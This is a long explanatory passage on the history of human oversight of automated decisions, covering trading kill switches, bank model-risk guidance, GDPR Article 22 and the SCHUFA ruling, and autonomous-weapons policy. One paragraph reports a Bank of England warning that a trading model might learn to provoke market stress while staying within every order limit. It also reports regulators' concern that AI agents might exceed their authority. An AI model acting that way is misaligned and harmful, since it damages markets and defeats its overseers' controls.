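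While a firm is trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. The regulation sets no fixed deadline for people to respond, requiring only that they do so "in a timely manner". A fixed deadline would be hard to justify, because withdrawing from a market too hastily can also cause damage. Still, going by Knight's figures, most of the money seems to be lost between the alert and the response.

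The rules on staff match the conditions for effective oversight fairly closely. A firm must have enough people who understand its algorithms and strategies, train them, and regularly evaluate their skills. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders. Compliance staff must either be able to use the kill function themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who can.

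Each year the firm reviews its algorithms, governance and controls. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm is judging itself, which is an obvious weakness. Knight's compliance department had also led an assessment of the firm's controls, and concluded that they satisfied the American rule.

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and an error in London in May 2022 tested them. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. Pop-up warnings did not stop the rest, because the trader could dismiss them without reading them all. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel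 the order after $1.4 billion of sales. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024, partly because it had no firm block on such a large order.

### Effective challenge of models

A bank's credit model poses a different problem because it may score applicants the same way for years without any single loan revealing that it underestimates the risk of a whole group of borrowers. European data protection law deals with how such scores affect applicants, while American banking supervisors were mainly concerned that the bank could lose money by trusting a bad estimate.

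In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It identifies two sources of risk, errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. More than a decade later, Sterz and colleagues set out similar conditions for overseers in general: fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power.

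Suppose a model predicts that 2 percent of a bank's new borrowers will default. A reviewer who did not build the model and has no stake in its approval would first examine its design and data, including whether the data cover a recession. After the bank starts using the model, the reviewer would check whether the bank still lends to the kind of customers it was built for, and later compare the predicted 2 percent with the actual default rate. If 4 percent default, the bank should adjust or replace the model. The guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year.

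This form of oversight avoids several problems with watching a machine in real time, because the reviewer has weeks to do the work and looks at thousands of outcomes together. But it is slow. Borrowers may take years to default, and by then the bank has made many more loans with the same model.

### The 2026 replacement

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps effective challenge, and reviewers should still have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Much of the rest is less strict. The guidance sets no minimum frequency for reviews. The quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' place in the organisation. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it adds suitable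 controls.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Examiners can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, since a small bank with one simple model does not need a large validation department. But reviewers who challenge a profitable model may have less influence when they can no longer say that supervisors expect them to challenge it.

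The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The regulators said they excluded both because they are new and changing rapidly. An article in American Banker objected that this left bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially AI agents, on their own. The guidance still tells banks to apply their general risk management to anything it excludes.

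### What supervisors have asked about AI

Examiners soon asked about the excluded systems anyway. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. They asked how banks organised human review and whether banks could shut a system down in an emergency, but did not prescribe any practice. In October, regulators wanted to know what stops AI agents from exceeding their authority and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

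On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners that covers AI in lending, market activities and other uses. It uses the federal government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Its main principle is that controls should grow with the consequences of a failure, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts (OCC, 2026). SMARS would also illustrate this principle.

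The framework, which creates no new requirements for banks, sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting, the assessment of loan applications, is in the second. At the bank with the loan program, having an officer approve each decision might therefore put the system in a lower tier, which gives the bank a reason to keep an officer there, even if only in name. The OCC seems aware of this. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether the overseers of high-consequence systems have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says the framework also discusses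 kill switches for agents that act incorrectly.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, much as the portfolio insurers did in 1987. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Limits on price, size and duplicate orders would have caught the obvious malfunction of Knight's router, but they would not catch a model that keeps every order within its limits. A trader watching that model might see only that it was making money.

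## Where did the legal right to a human decision come from?

Under European data protection law, a loan applicant may have the right to have a person make the decision. That right goes back to a statute France passed in 1978, when computers there still made few decisions about people.

### The SAFARI scandal

In the early 1970s France's national statistics institute was moving its register of individuals onto computers. Under a project called SAFARI, the state would have used a single identification number for each person across all public files, so that officials could link records held by different ministries. Vitalis observed in *Informatique et liberté* that the secrecy around the project did nothing to calm people's fears. In March 1974 *Le Monde* published an article about it by Philippe Boucher, headlined "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French", according to Vie publique. The prime minister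 forbade new links between files without his permission, and the government renamed the project and appointed a commission.

The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for existing abuses and found few. Private agencies that told employers which workers to distrust, for instance, had not yet computerised their files. Its members worried more about the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A program could detect contradictions in the data, but it had no "capacity for astonishment" at a conclusion that was logically sound and morally wrong. Even so, people who used the computer would usually have an interest in citing its authority.

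The commission did not object to computers helping to prepare a decision, provided that a person really exercised judgement before making it. It thought that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer would be an abdication.

The commission also recognised that a person could formally keep the power to decide but lose it in practice. For example, an official responsible for a city's transport plan usually could not examine how the planners' computer model worked, and had only common sense with which to question a mass of scientific-looking results. The specialists who built the model would then hold much of the real power. The commission wanted them to disclose their data and reasoning. It also wanted officials to declare when such a model had supported a decision affecting people's freedoms, and to answer questions from outside experts.

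### The French Act of 1978

The first version of the rule was a single sentence in the government's bill of August 1976. Under it, no court or administrative decision involving an appraisal of human conduct could be based solely on automated processing of information. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints the bill alongside the Act of 1978, which differs from it in three ways.

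Parliament extended the rule to private decisions, so a bank or an employer had the same duty as a ministry. It also removed the word *seul* ("sole") from the clause on court decisions, so a judge could not use a computer-generated profile even as one ground among several. But it narrowed the rule to processing that defined a person's "profile or personality". The bill would probably have covered a program that stopped a claimant's benefit after three missed appointments, since the program appraised the claimant's conduct. It is doubtful whether the final text did, because three missed appointments may not make a profile. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the final text, which dates from 21 December 1977 and became law on 6 January 1978.

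In his report on the bill for the Senate's law committee, Jacques Thyraud explained why such a rule was needed. According to Djeffal, Thyraud mentioned "crime coefficients" in the United States and the risk that decisions would lose their humane character, though he admitted that human decisions could be wrong too. He feared a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a decision required interpreting the law.

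Thyraud mainly feared that nobody would have to justify a decision made by a computer, even a correct one. A claimant can ask the official who signed a refusal to justify it, but the official could avoid doing so if allowed to answer that the computer decided.

The Act also gave people a right to know and challenge the information and reasoning used in automated processing that affected them (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022, *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*). Few other countries copied the rule on decisions at first. The early German data protection laws had no such rule, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection.

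### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

In 1990, the European Commission proposed extending the French rule to the rest of the Community. Its proposal for a data protection directive repeated the clause on administrative and private decisions almost word for word and allowed no exceptions. The Commission argued that people would otherwise lose any influence over powerful institutions that judged them by their "data shadow".

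The European Parliament asked for exceptions, including one for people who had consented, and for a right to challenge the arguments behind an unfavourable result. In its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission accepted exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but not for consent. It also warned that as software became more sophisticated, its results would have an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give them too much weight and so abdicate responsibility.

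The warning describes automation bias in someone who is in the loop. Yet the Commission attached it to a rule about decisions based *solely* on automatic processing, which gives no obvious help to an applicant whose file such a person has approved. The drafters probably meant "solely" more broadly than the word suggests. In the same document they objected to the strict application of a computer's results, and gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker only because of a computerised psychological test, even though a person presumably sends the rejection letter. But neither this version of the rule nor the final one specified how much a person had to contribute.

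Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995, required every member state to give people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Belgium turned the right into a prohibition on such decisions, while Sweden let people opt out.

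Hardly anyone used Article 15 of the Directive. According to *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022), authorities rarely enforced it and organisations easily circumvented it. In 1998 France's highest criminal court held that it did not cover a statistical comparison of a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues, because the analysis did not define a personality. One of the few successful cases came in January 2018, just before the Directive expired, when the Italian regulator found that a car-sharing company had profiled its customers to set personalised prices and fined it €60,000.

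### How Parliament lost the word "predominantly"

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 to replace the Directive, and it has applied since May 2018. Unlike a directive, the GDPR binds companies and public bodies without national legislation, and regulators can impose large fines for violations.

During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to close the gap identified in the 1992 warning. Its 2014 draft covered profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Where profiling led to measures with legal or similarly significant effects, those measures could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after it. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, did not accept this, and the compromise kept only "solely".

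| Text | Decisions covered | What it rules out | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Courts and public administration | Automated processing as the sole basis | None |
| French Act, 1978 | Courts | An automated profile as any part of the basis | None |
| French Act, 1978 | Public administration and private bodies | An automated profile as the sole basis | None |
| Directive, Article 15, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects | Automated evaluation of the person as the sole basis | Contract, law |
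| Parliament's draft, 2014 | Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects | Sole or predominant reliance on automation | None |
| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Automated processing as the sole basis | Contract, law, explicit consent |

A loan officer might give the program's score 90% of the weight and her own reading of the file the rest. Parliament's wording would have covered her decision. The final wording leaves it outside Article 22, so the applicant loses the safeguards as well as the prohibition. Applicants need those safeguards more when the officer adds little, but any real contribution from her removes them.

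There was a case against "predominantly" because it is hard to measure what share of a decision came from a score, and much ordinary lending would have failed the test. Lenders might have responded by giving more weight to officers' impressions, which can be less accurate and more prejudiced than the score.

### What Article 22 contains

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects. Unlike the Directive, the article does not require the processing to evaluate anyone's personality.

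An organisation may still make a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

In the first and third situations, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

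Under Article 22, the bank with the loan program therefore needs a human in the loop before any decision takes effect, unless an exception applies. If an applicant has explicitly consented to an instant online decision, for example, the program may refuse her by itself, and a person has to look at the case only if she asks. Lazcoz and de Hert call this person a human "on request". Article 22 does not require that person to monitor the system, so a wrong refusal goes unnoticed unless the applicant complains.

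The exceptions are wide enough that one legal scholar compared the article to Swiss cheese. Regulators have still enforced the safeguards. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it managed its riders by algorithm under the contract exception without providing those safeguards.

### Is it a prohibition or a right?

Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether this prohibits such decisions from the start or only lets people object to them. If people must invoke the right, a bank may automate its refusals until an applicant complains. Djeffal argues that this would tempt organisations to break the rule and hope few people noticed.

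The article's wording and its place in a chapter on individual rights favour the weaker reading. Its exceptions favour the stronger one, because organisations would hardly need advance consent for decisions that were lawful until somebody objected. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took the view in 2018 that Article 22 is a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. The EU's Court of Justice settled the point in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which described the article as a prohibition in principle that nobody needs to invoke individually.

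### The token reviewer

A prohibition on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid if any human involvement counts. A bank could hire someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. The EDPB's guidelines rule this out on paper by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the result and take other factors into account. But Huq notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the GDPR does not explain how to judge the quality of a review.

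Courts have sometimes accepted fairly limited human involvement. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, who collected more than 70 rulings, decisions and guidelines, also found that courts and regulators were becoming more demanding. These bodies examined the organisation around the decision, including its reporting lines and whether staff had received effective training. This is sensible, because a record that somebody clicked a button is poor evidence of what that person considered.

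Two Dutch courts disagreed about the same human review at Uber. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and maintained that a team in Kraków had examined the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as solely automated.

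The drivers knew enough to sue, but an applicant with a refusal letter usually cannot tell whether anyone read her file. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the people affected cannot see the person in the loop and have no specific right to learn who reviewed their case or how.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman who was refused a loan after a bad report from SCHUFA asked it how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

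This left the applicant unable to get an explanation from either the agency or the lender. The agency knew how the score was calculated but said it had made no decision. The lender, which had made the decision, could not explain the score and could also point to an employee who had handled the file. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice, had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

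On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself a solely automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have left a gap in protection. If a bank draws strongly on the score, the agency has therefore made a solely automated decision, even if a clerk at the bank then decides on the contract.

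The judgment restores part of what Parliament lost in the GDPR negotiations, because testing whether a lender draws strongly on a score looks a lot like testing whether it relies on it predominantly. The main difference is that SCHUFA, not the bank, must fit its scoring into one of the exceptions, and SCHUFA usually has no contract with the people it scores. The Court also expressed serious doubts about whether the German law on scoring qualified as legal authorisation.

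But a lender can try to avoid the judgment by claiming that the score is only one factor among many. SCHUFA immediately said that its customers generally regarded the score as important but not decisive by itself. Courts then have to examine how lenders behave, for example by counting how often a bank lends to people with poor scores. It is also unclear how far the Court's reasoning applies when a bank calculates the score itself. The bank then holds all the information, so the gap that concerned the Court is smaller, but the officer who approves the result may defer to it just as much.

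### Case law since SCHUFA

Austria's highest administrative court applied the new test within weeks, in a case about a program that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the public employment service were supposed to use the estimate as an aid. The court sent the case back to have it examined more closely whether the estimate in fact determined what the advisers did. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* can therefore apply within one organisation, and to the state as well as to businesses.

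The Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

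That ruling rests on the GDPR's right of access rather than Article 22, but the two depend on each other. A customer who asks for human intervention without knowing why the program refused her can do little more than ask for another look, and the person who reviews her case needs the explanation too.

### Dignity in Europe, objectivity in America

No comparable general right developed in the United States, which had computers and credit scores earlier than most of Europe. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the difference to political culture. European lawmakers treated automated decisions as a threat to the dignity of the person whose data the computer processed. American lawmakers promoted full automation because they saw computers as fair and objective.

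American credit law illustrates the second attitude. Under the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender may use age as a predictive factor in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as age does not count against elderly applicants. A loan officer who relies on personal judgement has less freedom to consider age, which makes sense if the main danger is a prejudiced officer.

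The contrast is convincing as a tendency, but there are exceptions on both sides. Thyraud and the French commission wrote as much about responsibility and power as about dignity. In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids federal agencies to cut someone's benefits because of a computer match until they have independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. Huq shows that American constitutional law also contains elements of a right to a human decision. It is hard to see how a machine could replace a criminal jury, for instance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor when judging whether an offender could live safely in the community.

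### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2020 that neither Europe nor America had found a good general reason for a right to a human decision. He confined his argument to decisions by the state and considered four possible justifications.

The simplest reason to want a human decision is accuracy. People may expect a human to make fewer mistakes, but humans are often less accurate. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was good at finding dangerous lead pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

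The second justification is that the affected person has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. The third is that machine decisions are defective because they lack reasons and attention to the individual. Huq replies that the line between human and machine decisions is less sharp than these objections assume. People choose the data and design the system, so a demand for a human decision is a demand about *when* humans are involved. Human minds are also opaque, and a loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the refusal.

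The last justification concerns wider effects on society, especially on who holds power. Huq does not think this supports a general right either. He would instead keep machines out of moral judgements and out of tasks where nothing measurable corresponds to what the state wants to know. For example, machines should not score employees on job performance if there is no good measure of it. For other decisions, he thinks people should have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality and could be enforced in court.

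In statistics, a score is calibrated if its predictions match outcomes. Among applicants with a predicted default risk of 10 percent, about 10 percent should default. Calibration is useful but limited. If 10 percent of all applicants default, a program that gives everyone a score of 10 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling applicants apart. Even a good score that is accurate on average across a thousand applicants can be wrong about one whose income fell because of parental leave. Huq's right is broader than statistical calibration, so its value depends largely on what due process would add.

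Huq himself describes a woman in Arkansas who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. A better-calibrated system would make such mistakes rarer, but she would still have needed somebody to take up her case. This seems to me the best reply to Huq, and it supports a right to human review after a machine's decision more clearly than a right to have a human decide initially.

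Lazcoz and de Hert offer another reply, which goes back to Thyraud. They largely accept that human intervention works badly as an individual right, but defend it as a way of making organisations accountable, because an organisation has to show that its reviewers are useful. It would do this through data protection impact assessments, the risk analyses that the GDPR requires before risky processing. If the evidence shows that reviewers just repeat the machine's output, the organisation cannot count them as a safeguard.

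Djeffal, writing about European law, takes a position closer to Huq's. He reads Article 22 as a duty to design systems that protect people's rights, with human intervention as only one of the available measures. Explanations can be the wrong measure, since a tax authority that explained how it picks returns for inspection would help people avoid inspection. Independent oversight might protect taxpayers better in that case.

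Crootof and colleagues warn that policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a human to an algorithm and expect the strengths of both. The name comes from the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at" and the tradition of Fitts's list. Jones had already included Europe's right to a human decision among her five case studies of automation laws that backfired. Both are strong objections to a right that a token reviewer can satisfy, but neither defeats a right to review by someone with time, information and authority.

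### Britain replaces Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

Under the new articles, an organisation may generally make a significant decision by solely automated means without fitting it into one of the three old exceptions. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The British bank with the loan program can now let the program refuse an applicant by itself, without her explicit consent or a contract that makes automation necessary.

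The British statute now states more clearly than the European text that a human reviewer must play a real part in the decision, because Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. However, ministers can make regulations under Article 22D on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could raise or lower the standard without a new Act.

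### The EU's proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposed version would instead list the situations in which organisations may make such decisions. These would still be when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

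The change to the contract exception matters more than the new opening. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank cannot rely on the exception if it could reasonably decide in a less intrusive way. Under the proposal, a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank that could easily employ loan officers could therefore leave the decision to a program, as long as the decision itself was necessary for the loan.

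The proposal becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council agree on it. It would keep an applicant's right to obtain human intervention after an automated decision. For many loans and other contracts, though, European law would no longer require a human in the loop when the decision is made, so a person might be involved only if the applicant knew she could ask for one.

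## How did human oversight become a principle of AI policy?

European data protection law gave people a right to a human decision only where a computer processed their personal data. The wider principle, that a person should oversee any AI system that can do serious harm, entered policy between 2012 and 2021. It first developed in a dispute about weapons, and European advisers then drew on part of that dispute in guidelines for civilian AI.

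### Armed robots and the loop

Engineers had talked about humans "in the loop" for decades, but campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase to a wide public. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which classified armed robots by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including those with a human on the loop whose supervision was so limited that the weapons were effectively unsupervised. The report argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did.

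Accidents with the American Patriot air-defence system had already shown how little a person in the loop might add. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms. They fired, killing both men aboard. In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet, killing its pilot.

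The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach makes sense when many missiles are incoming. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and the enemy launched few missiles. The radars therefore mostly tracked friendly aircraft, and any misclassification, even if rare, was likely to endanger an ally.

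### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which it had been drafting for some time. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban any class of weapon.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, even if it finds and tracks the target itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so the category includes weapons with a human on the loop. The Department of Defense's revised edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines target selection more precisely.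 An operator selects a target by picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by telling the weapon to look for a certain model of tank.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator. Supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review, though not from testing or operator training. A Patriot battery seems to fit the exemption. The 2012 edition did not let exempt systems select people as targets, and the 2023 edition limits them to equipment, but that includes jets with people inside.

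The 2023 edition also changed "human operator" to "operator", a revision that *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* discusses. The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it sounds. A defence official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

The phrase about human judgment did not change. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department had missed a chance to make it less ambiguous. Neither edition defines which level of judgment is appropriate. The US government left this open deliberately, explaining in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that no single level suits every weapon and situation. It added that judgment does not require manual control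 of the weapon, because people also exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it.

Such a flexible formula can stay the same even when practice changes greatly. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes a future shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring, and states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive does not require this, and its central phrase is compatible with either people or AI initiating actions.

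The directive may change too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning someone can monitor the system's operation and results and take corrective action, which is close to human oversight as civilian writers define it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. A Senate committee wants to put the phrase on human judgment into a statute, which would make it harder for a future administration to drop. Its draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

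### "Meaningful human control"

In April 2013, Article 36, a small British campaign group, proposed the more demanding formula of "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons.

Article 36 considered it unacceptable for a weapon to apply force with no human control, and also for a person to press a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second case. Writing for the group in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said that control would require predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to judge and intervene, and somebody who is accountable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked at least the accurate information, and arguably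 the time.

Suppose a commander judges that an area of forty square kilometres contains enemy radars and few civilians, and sends a drone to circle over it for six hours and attack any radar of a certain type. That may well satisfy the American formula. It is doubtful that it satisfies Article 36's, because the commander does not know where or when any particular attack will happen, or who will be beside the radar by then. A smaller area and a shorter flight would improve the commander's knowledge and make the control more meaningful. Article 36's phrase is also vague, because it does not specify how small the area or how short the flight must be. Article 36 meant it partly as an invitation to governments to work that out.

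States that build these weapons have reason to prefer "judgment" and "appropriate". Both words let a state's own officials set the standard, and neither rules out defences that must react faster than a person can. Governments that want a treaty tend to prefer "control", since it suggests a minimum that outsiders could hold an army to. Some governments use both vocabularies. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, current British military rules require "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

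### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Before the review conference of November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons, restrict others and keep people responsible for the use of force. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states supported negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

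Early on 21 November the parties agreed on a compromise. Government experts have two years to prepare an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled for "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement. A campaigner quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* said it put the problem off for two years.

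The experts will at least be drafting rules rather than debating whether to have any. The International Committee of the Red Cross has given them a fairly concrete model. It wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly. For other weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area and duration, and an effective way to switch the weapon off. Al Bayan reports that the Committee treats human targets separately because a fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders becomes protected within seconds, and recognising a surrender may require interpreting a gesture in context. These limits give more guidance on the commander's drone than the words "appropriate" or "meaningful" do.

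### Advisers bring the idea to Brussels

The European Union's advisers drew the idea of human oversight from more than one source. The European Economic and Social Committee, a body of employers, trade unions and other groups that advises on EU law, issued an opinion on AI in May 2017. It called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which people keep control of machines at all times. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, later joined the expert group that wrote the EU's AI ethics guidelines, which also use the term.

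In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, applied meaningful human control to AI and robotics generally and acknowledged that others had first suggested it for weapons. One of the group's members, the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, had just published, with Filippo Santoni de Sio, a theory of meaningful human control that covered self-driving cars as well as weapons. Under their theory, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system continuously, which made the idea easier to use for civilian products.

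The European Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not yet contain the term "human oversight", according to *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025). In the strategy, the Commission did ask that people be able to retrace the steps behind an AI system's decision. Two months later, it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society.

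### The Ethics Guidelines of 2019

The expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, contain seven requirements. "Human agency and oversight" is listed first, though the group gave all seven equal importance. A draft from December 2018 had listed ten requirements alphabetically, with human oversight and human autonomy as separate entries.

Agency means that people should be able to make their own informed choices about an AI system. The group cited Article 22 of the GDPR on this point. It also built on the 2018 statement by the ethics advisers and discussed autonomous weapons as one of its critical concerns.

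For oversight, the group used three terms, two of which Human Rights Watch had used in 2012 with different meanings.

| Term | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | EU expert group, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The robot uses force only on a human command | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| On the loop | The robot selects targets and fires, but an operator can override it | A person can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation |
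| Out of the loop | The robot acts without human input | Not used |
| In command | Not used | A person oversees the system's overall activity and effects, and decides when, how and whether to use it |

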